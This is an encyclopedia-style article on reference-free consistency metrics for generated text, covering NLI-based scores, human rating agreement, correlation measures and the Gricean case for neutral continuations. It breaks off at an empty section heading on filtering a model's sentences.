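# Reference-free consistency metrics for generated text and human judgements of quality

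## How a text can be scored without a model answer

Natural language generation is the part of computing that deals with programs that write, such as translators, summarisers, chatbots and story generators. Human readers give the most trusted verdict on the output, but they are slow and cost money, so developers often rely on automatic metrics, which are programs that take a generated text and return a number. Reference-free consistency metrics are automatic metrics that rate a text by whether it agrees with its source, with the text before it or with itself, without a human-written model answer.

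### Metrics with and without a reference text

The best-known metrics compare a generated text with a model answer, called a reference. BLEU, long the main metric for translation, and ROUGE, its counterpart for summaries, count the words and short word sequences that the generated text shares with a human-written one. BERTScore uses a language model to represent the words in both texts as numbers and compares those, so a synonym can count as a near match. These metrics have the form M(x, y, r), where x is the input, y the generated text and r the reference, though many of them ignore x. A reference-free metric does not use r. In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) write it as F(x, y) and check it against H(x, y), the score a person gives the same output.

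The input x is the original sentence for a translation, the document for a summary, and the conversation so far for a chatbot's reply. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, explain why many researchers want to drop the reference. Someone has to write and check it, one reference is rarely enough because the same content can be worded equally well in many ways, and a poor set of references makes the metric unreliable. In conversation, the idea of a reference is itself doubtful, since a question like "How was your weekend?" has no model reply.

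Scoring without a reference has a drawback. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) point out in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* that such a metric works from the same input as the system under test, so in effect one text-generating model evaluates another.

### Entailment, neutral and contradiction

Many consistency scores are based on natural language inference (NLI), an older task of deciding how one text, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. The relation is entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the two cannot both be true, and neutral if the premise does not settle whether the hypothesis is true.

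Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, asked online workers to write examples for these labels. The workers saw captions of photographs, without the photographs, and wrote three new captions for each: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. The resulting collection, SNLI, has about 570,000 labelled pairs. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the three hypotheses below. An NLI classifier is a model trained on such pairs. It returns three probabilities that add up to one. The probabilities in the table are made up to show the usual pattern.

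| Hypothesis | Label | P(entailment) | P(neutral) | P(contradiction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | entailment | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | neutral | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | contradiction | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.96 |

In a code sample on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, a classifier compares the premise "The cat is sleeping under the sun" with the hypothesis "It's raining, and the cat is getting wet." It gives 1.3 per cent for entailment, 8.2 per cent for neutral and 90.5 per cent for contradiction.

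The order of the two texts matters. "Two running dogs" entails "animals outdoors", but the reverse pair is neutral because animals outdoors need not be two running dogs.

Researchers also differ on how strictly they define the labels. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022) uses truth values. If the premise is true, an entailed hypothesis must be true, a contradictory one must be false and a neutral one could be either. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) prompts a large language model to judge only whether the hypothesis is "most likely true" or "most likely false". Under that wording, a hypothesis that is very probable but not certain counts as entailment rather than neutral. Even with a fixed definition, the neutral class varies widely. *Uncertain Natural Language Inference* (2019) replaced the labels with people's estimates of how probable each hypothesis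 was, and found that pairs with the same label could have very different estimates.

Labelling two sentences as contradictory implicitly assumes that they are about the same thing. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. These contradict each other only if they describe the same boat, and are otherwise neutral. Always assuming a shared event does not help, because then a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment would contradict one about a sandwich. SNLI largely solved this problem by using photo captions, which tied both sentences to a single scene. Ordinary generated text is not tied to a scene in this way, but a classifier trained on captions will still return three confident-looking numbers for it.

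Later training sets are broader. MultiNLI, introduced by Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, contains 433,000 pairs from ten genres of speech and writing. Classifiers can exploit flaws in these collections. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) reports that negation in SNLI hypotheses is correlated with the contradiction label, so a classifier can often get the label right without the premise.

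To turn NLI into a reference-free metric, one uses the input x as the premise and the generated text y as the hypothesis, then chooses which probability to report. The sentence about the puppies and the stick scores 0.04 if the metric is P(entailment) and 0.94 if it is 1 − P(contradiction). Both metrics are called consistency scores, and they differ almost entirely in how they score neutral text.

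### Four things called consistency

The word "consistency" has several meanings. Suppose a chatbot has a timetable on which the train leaves at 9:40. If it replies that the train leaves at 9:15, the reply is inconsistent with its source. If the chatbot said earlier that the train runs on Sundays and now says that it does not, the reply is inconsistent with the preceding text. A reply can also be inconsistent with itself, for example if its first sentence describes a direct train and its last describes a change of trains. And if the user asks the same question five times and gets three different departure times, the answers are inconsistent with one another, even though each may have no flaw when read alone.

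An NLI classifier can be used for any of these, with a different premise each time. Ito and colleagues describe using the source document as the premise for summaries and the earlier turns as the premise for dialogue. Mersinias and Mahowald (2023), in *For Generated Text, Is NLI-Neutral Text the Best Text?*, test each new sentence against both the prompt and the sentences already written. *HAD* (2025), a classification of language-model errors, separates conflict with the input from conflict within the output. Measuring agreement between repeated answers requires more than one output, so the score describes the system's general behaviour more than any single text.

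A good score on one of these relations is poor evidence about the others, and consistent answers in particular are easily mistaken for correct ones. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) had the language model Claude 3 Sonnet label SNLI pairs twenty times each, with the randomness of its output turned up. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance. The model's labels agreed with one another at 0.97, but its majority label agreed with the human majority at 0.63.

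Consistency with a source, or faithfulness, is different from factuality. A text is faithful if its source supports everything in it, and factual if what it says is true. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying that the agency rejected the vaccine is both unfaithful and false. If the article did not name the manufacturer, a summary that correctly added Merck would be true but still unfaithful. If the article misstated the year as 2017, a summary that repeated the error would be faithful but false.

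*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) found invented or distorted content in more than 70 per cent of the one-sentence summaries that systems of the time produced. Most of this content was neither faithful to the source nor factual, but some of the added material was true. An NLI check with the source as premise can test only faithfulness, because testing factuality requires evidence from outside the source. The literature does not always distinguish these terms, and "factual consistency" usually means support by the source.

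### What people rate

A metric is only as credible as the human scores it is checked against, and people score texts in different ways. The simplest is a holistic rating, one number for the whole text. Mersinias and Mahowald had two undergraduates rate passages from 1 to 5 for overall quality. The students also marked error spans, the exact stretches of text that were off the prompt, self-contradictory, incoherent or redundant. Translation research uses a more elaborate version of span marking, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which is expensive because it relies on experienced annotators.

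Ratings of separate aspects give more detail than a single overall score but less than marked spans. The standard collection for summaries is *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), in which annotators rated the output of 16 systems on 100 news articles from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Consistency there means factual agreement with the article, or faithfulness. One summary, about a guard at Buckingham Palace who slipped on a manhole cover, says the incident "was caught on a manhole cover". Experts gave it 4.7 for fluency and 2.0 for consistency, while crowd workers gave it 3.4 for both, so a metric that matched the experts on this summary would appear wrong when compared with the crowd workers.

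So the choice of annotators matters, and so does how much they agree. The usual measure of agreement is kappa, which like alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. *Play the Shannon Game With Language Models* (2021) reports a kappa of 0.71 for the SummEval experts. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025) tried the same four aspects in its own multilingual work, but agreement was near zero because annotators struggled to tell the four apart, so it kept only coherence and consistency. For the NLI labels on SNLI, Bowman and colleagues found a kappa of 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral, the label used when the premise doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true.

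Such disagreement between annotators limits how closely a metric can be shown to match their ratings. Suppose each rating is the text's true quality plus a random error, and the errors are independent and equally large for all annotators. If two annotators' ratings have a correlation of ρ (defined below, on a scale from −1 to 1), a perfect metric would correlate with either annotator's ratings at √ρ. Mersinias and Mahowald's two raters correlated at 0.77 on holistic quality, so the maximum under these assumptions is about 0.88. A metric could exceed that only by learning one rater's habits.

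The ceiling is higher than the 0.77 that a second person reaches, so a metric can outscore a human annotator, as has happened in translation. In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) ranked human annotators alongside metrics, using expert MQM scores as the standard. On the 2024 English–Spanish test, two reference-free metrics scored about 86 out of 100 for reproducing the experts' ranking of systems, while human annotators working under a different protocol scored 80. Proietti and colleagues do not conclude that the metrics are better judges. The metrics may only match the experts' protocol, or those particular experts, more closely than the other annotators do.

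Average agreement can also make a metric look better than it is. Over all SNLI pairs, Elangovan and colleagues found machine–human agreement of 0.63 and human–human agreement of 0.68, which looks close. On the 55 per cent of pairs where every annotator chose the same label, human–human agreement is 1.00 by definition, but machine–human agreement was only 0.69. The contested pairs had hidden this gap, because where two people disagree, even a random label matches their labels at least as well as they match each other.

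A model can also look worse than it is. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, read through 40 MultiNLI pairs that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B got wrong and found some ambiguity in every one. The ChaosNLI project has 100 human labels for each of many MultiNLI pairs, and on one of the supposed errors, 31 of the 100 people chose the same label as the model.

### Measuring agreement

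Most studies sum up the match between metric and people in a correlation coefficient. Pearson's r asks how close the two sets of scores come to a straight line. With metric scores f, human scores h, and bars for their means:

r = Σ(f − f̄)(h − h̄) / √( Σ(f − f̄)² · Σ(h − h̄)² )

Pearson's coefficient is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one, and 0 when there is no linear relation. Spearman's coefficient is the same calculation on ranks instead of scores. A metric that puts every text in the right order but gives all the good ones nearly the same score has a Spearman correlation of 1 and a lower Pearson correlation. However, *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) notes that rank correlation penalises a metric heavily for swapping two systems whose scores hardly differ.

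When the human judgement is a yes or no, such as faithful or unfaithful, researchers often evaluate a metric by its balanced accuracy. They set a threshold on the metric, then average the share of faithful texts it passes and the share of unfaithful texts it rejects. Suppose 90 of 100 summaries are faithful. A metric that passes all 100 has an accuracy of 90 per cent but a balanced accuracy of 50 per cent, the same as random guessing. A metric that passes 72 of the 90 faithful summaries and rejects 6 of the 10 unfaithful ones has a lower accuracy, 78 per cent, but a higher balanced accuracy, 70 per cent.

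*Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to correlate a metric's scores with human scores when N systems each write a text for the same M inputs. Pooling all N × M texts and correlating their scores measures example-level agreement. Averaging each system's scores over the M inputs and then correlating the N averages measures system-level agreement. (Durmus and colleagues instead count how often the metric picks the better of two systems.) Example-level agreement can also be measured by correlating scores within each input or within each system and then averaging the correlations. Gao and colleagues combined these four groupings with three correlation coefficients and used the resulting twelve measures to rank 32 metrics on SummEval. No two measures gave the same ranking, and changing the grouping made more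 difference than changing the coefficient. A reported correlation of 0.6 with human judgement is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which grouping and coefficient were used.

Averaging each system's scores lets errors on single texts cancel, which can raise the system-level correlation well above the example-level one, but it does not make the correlation more stable. When Gao and colleagues randomly split the inputs in half and ranked the metrics on each half, the two rankings agreed least under system-level grouping. A metric can also have a high system-level correlation and still be useless on single texts, as the following invented scores for three systems with three texts each illustrate.

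| System | Human ratings | Human mean | Metric scores | Metric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4, 3 | 4 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.7 |
| B | 2, 4, 3 | 3 | 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.5 |

The metric ranks the three systems in the same order as people do, A above B above C, and the system-level Pearson correlation is exactly 1. With only three systems, random scores would produce the right order one time in six. Across all nine texts pooled together, the Pearson and Spearman correlations are both exactly 0, and within each system the metric reverses the human ranking. A buyer could therefore use this metric to choose between the three systems, but a developer who used it to pick the best of three drafts from system A would pick the worst.

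## The argument that good text is neutral to what came before

The usual argument for metrics that reward neutral text comes from the philosophy of conversation. A good speaker tells the listener something and does not waste words. A sentence that follows from the speaker's earlier statements tells the listener nothing new, and one that contradicts them undoes them. A good speaker therefore avoids both, which leaves only neutral sentences.

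### From Grice's maxims to neutral sentences

This picture of the good speaker goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that people in a conversation normally follow a cooperative principle, under which each contributes what the purpose of the talk requires at that point. He divided this into four groups of maxims. Under Quantity, speakers should be as informative as the purpose requires, and no more. Under Quality, they should say only what they believe and have evidence for. Relation has a single maxim, "Be relevant", and Manner covers clarity, brevity and order. Grice thought that similar expectations apply outside talk. For example, someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six.

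*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses three continuations of "I have two cats" to show how the maxims bear on entailment. "I don't have a cat" contradicts this opening. "I have a cat" is consistent with it but adds nothing, because anyone with two cats has a cat. "One is orange" is neutral, and is the only one of the three a person would be likely to say.

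Mersinias and Mahowald predict from this that earlier sentences will neither entail nor contradict most of what a speaker says next. They tested whether a language model writes better when a filter keeps only neutral sentences.

Grice called the maxim against saying too much "disputable", since extra information might only waste time. He thought that a long-winded speaker deserved milder criticism than one who says something he believes to be false. A metric that reports P(neutral) does not capture this distinction. P(neutral) equals 1 − P(entailment) − P(contradiction), so a harmless repetition can score as badly as a contradiction.

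Grice wanted to explain how people convey things they do not literally say, not to set a standard for good writing. Many of his examples are of speakers who openly break a maxim for effect. He also admitted that he had stated the maxims as if the purpose of talk were the efficient exchange of information, which he considered too narrow. The argument for neutral text is therefore strongest for plain informative prose and weaker for stories, jokes and quarrels.

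### The speaker model and the entailment test

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, put part of Grice's theory into a formula. Their question was whether a program that sees nothing but text could work out which sentences entail which. They assume that every text comes from a "Gricean speaker", who has said x, believes the world to be in state w, and chooses the next sentence y with probability

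p(y | x, w) ∝ exp( i(y | x, w) − c(y) )

Here i(y | x, w) is the information that y gives a listener who has already taken in x, and c(y) is the cost of saying y, which rises with its length. The sign ∝ means that the values for all possible sentences are scaled to add up to one. (The 2022 version also multiplies the information by a constant, which the 2024 paper leaves out.)

Suppose that each sentence about cats has a cost of 1, and that "One is orange" carries 3 units of information. "I have a cat" carries 0, because the listener already knows it. The two sentences get weights of exp(2) and exp(−1), so the speaker is about 20 times as likely to say "One is orange" as "I have a cat". "I don't have a cat" is false, so its information is negative. If the listener takes every sentence literally, that information is minus infinity, and the speaker never says the sentence.

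Information and cost are not visible in a collection of texts. All that an observer can count is how often one sentence follows another. The entailment test recovers the information from those frequencies in two steps. Let $ stand for the end of the text, which conveys nothing. The formula then gives

p(xy) / p(x$) = exp( c($) − c(y) ) × A(x, y)

where A(x, y) is an average of exp(i(y | x, w)) over the states of the world in which someone might have said x, weighted mainly by how likely they were to say it. If x entails y, then y is uninformative in every one of those states. Each term in the average is exp(0), so A(x, y) is 1 and only the costs remain.

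The second step removes the costs by looking at y followed by itself. Every sentence entails itself, so A(y, y) is 1 and p(yy) / p(y$) equals exp(c($) − c(y)). Dividing one ratio by the other and taking logarithms gives the test score:

log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$) = log A(x, y)

The score is zero when x entails y. In words, saying y after x is then exactly as redundant as saying y twice.

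The original theorem also wrongly stated the reverse, that a score of zero always means entailment. An erratum, which Merrill and colleagues summarise, adds that y may instead nearly contradict x. This is possible because an average can equal 1 even though none of its terms does. Suppose that y is false in nine out of ten equally weighted states, which contribute 0 each, and that in the tenth it conveys 2.3 units of information, which contributes exp(2.3), or about 10. The average is 1 and the score is zero, just as for a redundant sentence. On a strict definition this y is neutral, because x leaves it possible, so the test cannot always distinguish entailment from an unlikely kind of neutral sentence.

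Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen tried the test on an artificial language with three possible worlds and seven utterances, one for each non-empty set of worlds. They generated up to ten million texts from a Gricean speaker and trained simple models on them. Scores were much closer to zero for entailed pairs than for others, as the theory predicts. Real language is far harder, and they estimated that a test based on counting sentences in a corpus would need about 10¹⁰ training sentences to be reliable for four-word sentences and about 10¹⁷ for ten-word sentences.

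They also named two ways the speaker is too simple. The listener takes in everything at the first hearing, so the speaker never has a reason to repeat anything. The speaker also wants to be informative about the world in general, rather than about a particular question the conversation is meant to answer.

### Entailed sentences in human writing

If people wrote like Gricean speakers, an entailed sentence would be an unlikely continuation. Merrill and colleagues checked this with twelve language models released up to 2023, from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. They used the models' probabilities to compute the test score for sentence pairs from four large NLI collections, including MultiNLI, and measured how well the score separated entailed pairs from the rest using ROC-AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen entailed pair scores higher than a randomly chosen pair without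 entailment, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

Entailed pairs got higher scores than the other pairs, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The reversal was generally stronger in models that were better at predicting ordinary text, and in one model, Pythia 12B, it grew during training, so it was not a quirk of weak models. It also remained when Merrill and colleagues left out the contradictions and compared entailed sentences directly with neutral ones, which is the comparison that matters most for the argument.

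Pairs built around "and" and "or", and pairs with numbers, were exceptions that mostly followed the original theory. For instance, "I saw James" entails "I saw James or Olivia", but hardly anyone has a reason to write the second sentence after the first.

Language models may misjudge probabilities, and Merrill and colleagues accept that systematic errors of this kind could have produced the reversal, so they also examined human writing directly. They cut documents from six sources into runs of six consecutive sentences and used two NLI classifiers, built on the language models T5 and RoBERTa, to decide whether the first five entailed the sixth. They kept the cases on which both classifiers agreed, then read those and removed the mistakes. One mistake involved a text that gave a club's membership as around 230,000 and then, in the next sentence, as over 230,000.

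| Source | Entailed according to both, after checking by hand (%) | Both, before checking (%) | RoBERTa alone (%) | T5 alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-News | 1.88 | 2.11 | 2.82 | 2.11 |
| Yahoo! Answers | 0.82 | 0.82 | 8.16 | 1.63 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1.78 | 1.53 |
| Reuters news | 0.38 | 0.51 | 1.53 | 0.64 |
| Books | 0.27 | 0.33 | 1.31 | 0.40 |
| Wikipedia | 0.24 | 0.30 | 1.69 | 0.47 |

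These rates are low, but the model predicts much lower ones. Merrill and colleagues conservatively assume that a writer who could add an entailed sentence could instead write at least one equally long sentence with 10 units of information. A Gricean speaker would then choose the entailed sentence at most once for every 22,000 times (exp(10)) they chose the alternative. The observed rates are roughly 50 to 400 times higher than this limit of about 0.005 per cent.

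Most human sentences are still not entailed by what comes just before them. When a sentence counts as entailed only if two classifiers agree, the share not entailed ranges from about 98 per cent in Multi-News to 99.8 per cent in Wikipedia. This rule must miss some entailed sentences, so the true share may be somewhat lower, but even by RoBERTa's highest entailment figure, more than nine in ten sentences are not entailed. The study did not count contradictions, so its figures do not show exactly how many of these sentences are neutral.

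The reversed test and the low rates are compatible because there are far more neutral continuations than entailed ones. If ten entailed sentences had a probability of 0.1 per cent each, and a million neutral ones shared the remaining 99 per cent, each entailed sentence would be about a thousand times as likely as the average neutral one, yet the next sentence would still be neutral 99 times in 100. The argument is therefore right that the next sentence is usually neutral, but wrong that writers avoid a sentence because it is entailed.

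Merrill and colleagues sorted the entailed sentences they found by hand, which they admit is partly subjective. They classed 44.44 per cent as repetitions and 35.56 per cent as summaries or conclusions, and the rest fitted neither group clearly. One Yelp reviewer complains that a beer came with a lemon in it, then adds "Not an orange- a lemon." Another lists what was wrong with some oysters and ends by calling them disappointing. A Wikipedia article rules out one classification of an extinct animal step by step, then states the one that is left. None of these sentences looks like a fault, and the one in the Wikipedia article is the point of its passage.

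Careful speakers repeat what matters because listeners miss things. Merrill and colleagues tested whether this explains the reversal. If it does, repeating x several times before y should restore the predicted direction, since a listener who has heard x five times has almost certainly taken it in. The direction stayed reversed. Repeating x did make the test more accurate, but padding the text with blank spaces helped nearly as much, so the gain probably came from letting the models do more computation.

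They had more success with explanation. A conclusion can be hard to take in when it comes alone and easy after the reasons for it. To allow for this, they let the cost of y depend on what came before, and write Δ(x, y) for the amount by which hearing x first lowers that cost. The score then becomes

log A(x, y) + Δ(x, y) − Δ(y, y)

If x entails y and makes y much easier to grasp, Δ(x, y) is large and the score goes up, which matches the observed direction. If this account is right, irrelevant material in x should weaken the effect. In the largest models, the score for "Olivia lives in France" after "Olivia lives in Paris" fell as the researchers added sentences about where other people live. Smaller models gave mixed results, and Merrill and colleagues call the evidence weak. The account also does not yet specify what determines the cost, or fully explain why pairs with "or" and with numbers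 behave differently.

More basically, the claim that entailed sentences add nothing is true only for a listener who sees every consequence of what they have heard. Each line of a mathematical proof follows from the axioms and the lines before it, so in the model a proof conveys nothing to a reader who knows the axioms. Yet real readers learn a great deal from proofs. They can even learn something from a tautology, such as Grice's example "War is war", which every premise entails. He held that its literal content is empty and that the hearer gets the message by working out why the speaker chose to say it.

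### When good text contradicts itself

The objection to contradiction looks stronger because two contradictory sentences cannot both be true, but the false one may be the earlier one. Suppose a chatbot writes that a train leaves at 9:15, checks the timetable, and adds "Sorry, it leaves at 9:40." The correction contradicts the text before it and makes the answer better. It also follows Grice's maxim of Quality, since the chatbot could remain consistent only by standing by a false statement. The formal model cannot represent this, because Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen define the meaning of a text as the set of possible worlds in which all its sentences are true. No world makes both departure times true, so the set for the corrected answer is empty.

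The second speaker in a debate is supposed to contradict the first. The objection to contradiction can still hold if it applies only to sentences by the same speaker, but an NLI classifier takes two pieces of text as input, with no information about who produced them. A metric that penalises contradiction could therefore give a good debate transcript a lower score than one in which the second speaker changes the subject.

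Fiction is harder to accommodate because a single voice may contradict itself on purpose. A novel can report in its first chapter that the captain drowned and bring him back in the ninth. A narrator who swears that he never met the victim may later mention what they ate at dinner, and the reader learns from the contradiction that he lies. A careless author who forgot the first chapter could write the same pair of sentences. The classifier would give both authors the same label, and telling them apart requires reading the rest of the book.

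Some apparent contradictions come only from the labelling convention that premise and hypothesis describe the same situation. Williams and colleagues expected this convention to cause trouble when they moved from photo captions to more abstract writing, such as government documents, and were surprised that it did not. Their annotators seemed to share one definition of the task and apply it across genres. The labels are therefore reliable, but the convention does not suit continuous text, which keeps moving to other people, places and times. For example, "A man is asleep on the bench. A man is running for the bus" is contradictory if both sentences are about the same man, but consistent as a description of a bus station with two men in it.

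The narrower claim that remains is that a contradiction is a fault when one speaker makes it by accident, about the same thing, and leaves it unresolved. Many contradictions in generated text are probably of this kind, but the NLI label alone does not identify them.

### Why neutral text need not be good

Given these exceptions, the argument shows at most that good text is usually neutral. A metric relies on the converse, that a neutral sentence is probably good. This does not follow, just as most right-handed people are not surgeons even though most surgeons are right-handed.

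The NLI label "neutral" can apply equally to helpful, useless and false replies. In one of Grice's examples, a driver standing by a car says "I am out of petrol", and a passer-by replies "There is a garage round the corner." The reply is neutral because running out of petrol neither implies nor excludes a nearby garage, and it is helpful because the driver can infer that the garage is probably open. If the passer-by had instead said "Mozart was born in 1756", the reply would also have been neutral, and it would have been true and informative but useless to the driver. "Mozart was born in 1856" would have been neutral to the driver's remark as well, but false.

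Grice excluded the useless reply with the maxim of Relation, which the argument for neutral text leaves out. He observed that conversations do not normally consist of "a succession of disconnected remarks". Yet a text made up entirely of such remarks could be neutral throughout. The formal speaker also has no requirement to be relevant. It is rewarded for information on any subject, so after "I have two cats" it will choose Mozart's date of birth over the colour of a cat if the date is more informative and takes no more effort to say.

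Adding relevance to the metric would not be simple. Grice found questions about what counts as relevant "exceedingly difficult". In another of his examples, a guest at a genteel tea party calls an absent woman an old bag, and after an appalled silence someone remarks on the delightful weather. The remark conveys that the guest should not have insulted her, and it does so by having nothing to do with what came before.

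How well a neutral label identifies good text depends on how often bad text is neutral too. Mersinias and Mahowald examined this in GPT-3 text that annotators had already marked for errors. The classifier labelled 92 to 95 per cent of the correct passages neutral, but also 64 to 88 per cent of the faulty ones, depending on the type of error and the randomness of the output. Suppose that 140 of 200 passages are good and 60 are bad, and that 95 per cent of the good ones and 75 per cent of the bad ones are neutral. Then 133 of the 178 neutral passages are good, so a neutral label raises the chance that a passage is good from 70 per cent to only 75. Of the 22 passages that are not neutral, 15 are bad, or 68 per cent, compared with 30 per cent overall. On these numbers, a classifier would be more useful for flagging suspect passages than for picking out good ones.

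Some tasks call for entailed text rather than neutral text. Every sentence of a summary should follow from the document, and a neutral sentence adds something the document does not support, so scores for support by a source usually reward entailment. This is compatible with Grice's reasoning. In the speaker model, an entailed sentence is uninformative to a listener who has already taken in x. But people often read a summary because they have not read the document, so a sentence that follows from the document can still tell them something new. The same is true of a translation, or of an answer drawn from a manual.

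Within the summary, each sentence should still add something to the one before. Suppose a newspaper reports that a town council voted seven to two to close the library, and a summary reads "The council voted to close the library. The vote was seven to two." The article entails the second sentence, but that sentence is neutral to the first sentence of the summary. A metric that rewards neutral text would give the second sentence a high score if the premise were the summary's first sentence and a low score if the premise were the article, although the sentence is equally good either way.

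## Experiments that select for neutral text

Mersinias and Mahowald tested the case for neutral text in two ways. They compared NLI labels with the errors readers had marked in text by GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Then they generated text with a smaller model, using a filter that allowed only neutral sentences, and had people rate the results.

### NLI labels and errors in GPT-3 text

The marked errors come from SCARECROW, a collection of about 1,300 short news-style passages that Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) built and describe in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* A language model continued a prompt, the first sentence of a news article, for 80 to 145 tokens (words or parts of words). Ten trained crowd workers then marked the problems in each passage and sorted them into ten types.

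Mersinias and Mahowald used four of the types. Off-prompt text is unrelated to the prompt or contradicts it, as when a passage about dogs replacing children turns to visits to the dentist. Redundant text repeats itself. Self-contradictory text conflicts with itself, like a report that a shopping mall will furlough hundreds of workers but has no plans to restrict their hours. Incoherent text is confusing in some other way, as when a husband draws a map of cheese toast on his wife's toast.

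They looked at passages written at two levels of randomness, set by a number called p. A language model gives every possible next token a probability and draws one. Nucleus sampling limits the draw to the most probable tokens, using just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to at least p. Suppose a sentence begins "The council voted to", and the model gives "close" a probability of 0.50, "approve" 0.20, "raise" 0.10, "ban" 0.10 and "postpone" 0.06, with 0.04 left for everything else. At p = 0.40 the model always writes "close", while at p = 0.96 it can write any of the five words. Text tends to be repetitive when p is low and off-topic or nonsensical when p is high.

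The NLI classifier was BART-large-mnli, trained on MultiNLI. It took the prompt as the premise and the whole continuation as the hypothesis. An error counted if at least half of the annotators had marked it. The table gives the percentage of passages that received each label.

| Passages | Neutral, p = 0.40 | Entailment, p = 0.40 | Contradiction, p = 0.40 | Neutral, p = 0.96 | Entailment, p = 0.96 | Contradiction, p = 0.96 |
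|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 83.6 | 12.9 | 3.4 | 86.2 | 1.4 | 12.4 |
| Correct | 95.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 91.6 | 0.5 | 7.9 |
| Off-prompt | 87.5 | 0 | 12.5 | 76.9 | 0 | 23.1 |
| Self-contradictory | 75.0 | 0 | 25.0 | 80.0 | 0 | 20.0 |
| Incoherent | none | none | none | 63.6 | 4.5 | 31.8 |
| Redundant | 68.9 | 28.9 | 2.2 | 76.7 | 6.7 | 16.7 |

Most passages in every group are neutral, but the rates of entailment and contradiction vary more between groups. At low randomness, entailment is nearly nine times as common among redundant passages as among correct ones. At high randomness, contradiction is about three times as common among off-prompt passages as among correct ones, and four times as common among incoherent ones.

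Mersinias and Mahowald also correlated the label probabilities with the share of each text that annotators had marked. At low randomness, a higher P(neutral) was associated with less redundancy. At high randomness, they report no significant correlations for P(neutral), but they do report that higher probabilities of contradiction and of entailment were each associated with more off-prompt and incoherent text. The entailment result is odd, since no off-prompt passage was labelled as entailment.

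The classifier compared each passage only with its prompt, so it could not detect conflicts between sentences within the passage. It could also miss redundancy, because a passage can repeat itself without repeating the prompt. The link between redundancy and entailment probably comes from passages that restate their opening sentence.

### How much a neutral label reveals

A likelihood ratio expresses how strongly a label should change one's opinion of a passage:

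LR = P(neutral label | correct) / P(neutral label | faulty)

A ratio of 1 means that the label carries no information. For off-prompt passages at low randomness, the ratio is 0.950 / 0.875, or 1.09. If a passage is equally likely to be correct or off-prompt, a neutral label raises the chance that it is correct from 50 per cent to 52. For redundant passages, the ratio is 0.950 / 0.689, or 1.38, and the chance rises to 58 per cent. A neutral label is therefore almost no evidence that a passage is relevant, and weak evidence that it does not repeat itself.

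A label other than neutral is more informative. About 31 per cent of the redundant passages have one, compared with 5 per cent of the correct ones. Starting again from even odds, such a label raises the chance that the passage is redundant to 86 per cent.

Some of these percentages rest on very few passages. Mersinias and Mahowald do not give the counts, but they can be reconstructed. SCARECROW has 116 GPT-3 passages at p = 0.40, and the low-randomness percentages fit 60 correct passages, 45 redundant, 8 off-prompt and 4 self-contradictory, with one passage counted twice. The 87.5 per cent for off-prompt text would then be seven passages out of eight, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 47 per cent to nearly 100. If the eighth passage had also been neutral, the likelihood ratio would have fallen to 0.95, and a neutral label would have counted very slightly against relevance.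 The result for redundancy is firmer, because 14 of the 45 redundant passages were non-neutral, compared with 3 of the 60 correct ones.

The reconstructed counts also suggest that "correct" meant only that no majority had marked any of the four errors. Such a passage could still contain bad arithmetic or a false statement, which SCARECROW records under other types. It could also contain one of the four errors if most annotators had missed it, which was common. When Dou and colleagues compared each annotator with the other nine, a single annotator's marks covered only 35 per cent of the redundant text found by the others combined, and 9 per cent of the self-contradictory text.

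Another complication is that GPT-3 wrote 50 of the 116 passages with a frequency penalty, which lowers a token's score each time the model uses it. The redundant passages probably come mostly from the other 66. Using the penalty to reduce repetition also takes much less computation than using an NLI classifier. Dou and colleagues found that GPT-3 made about as few errors as human writers when it always chose the highest-scoring token with the full penalty on. When it chose tokens the same way without the penalty, it made more errors than GPT-2 XL, a model less than a hundredth its size.

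### Filtering a model's sentences

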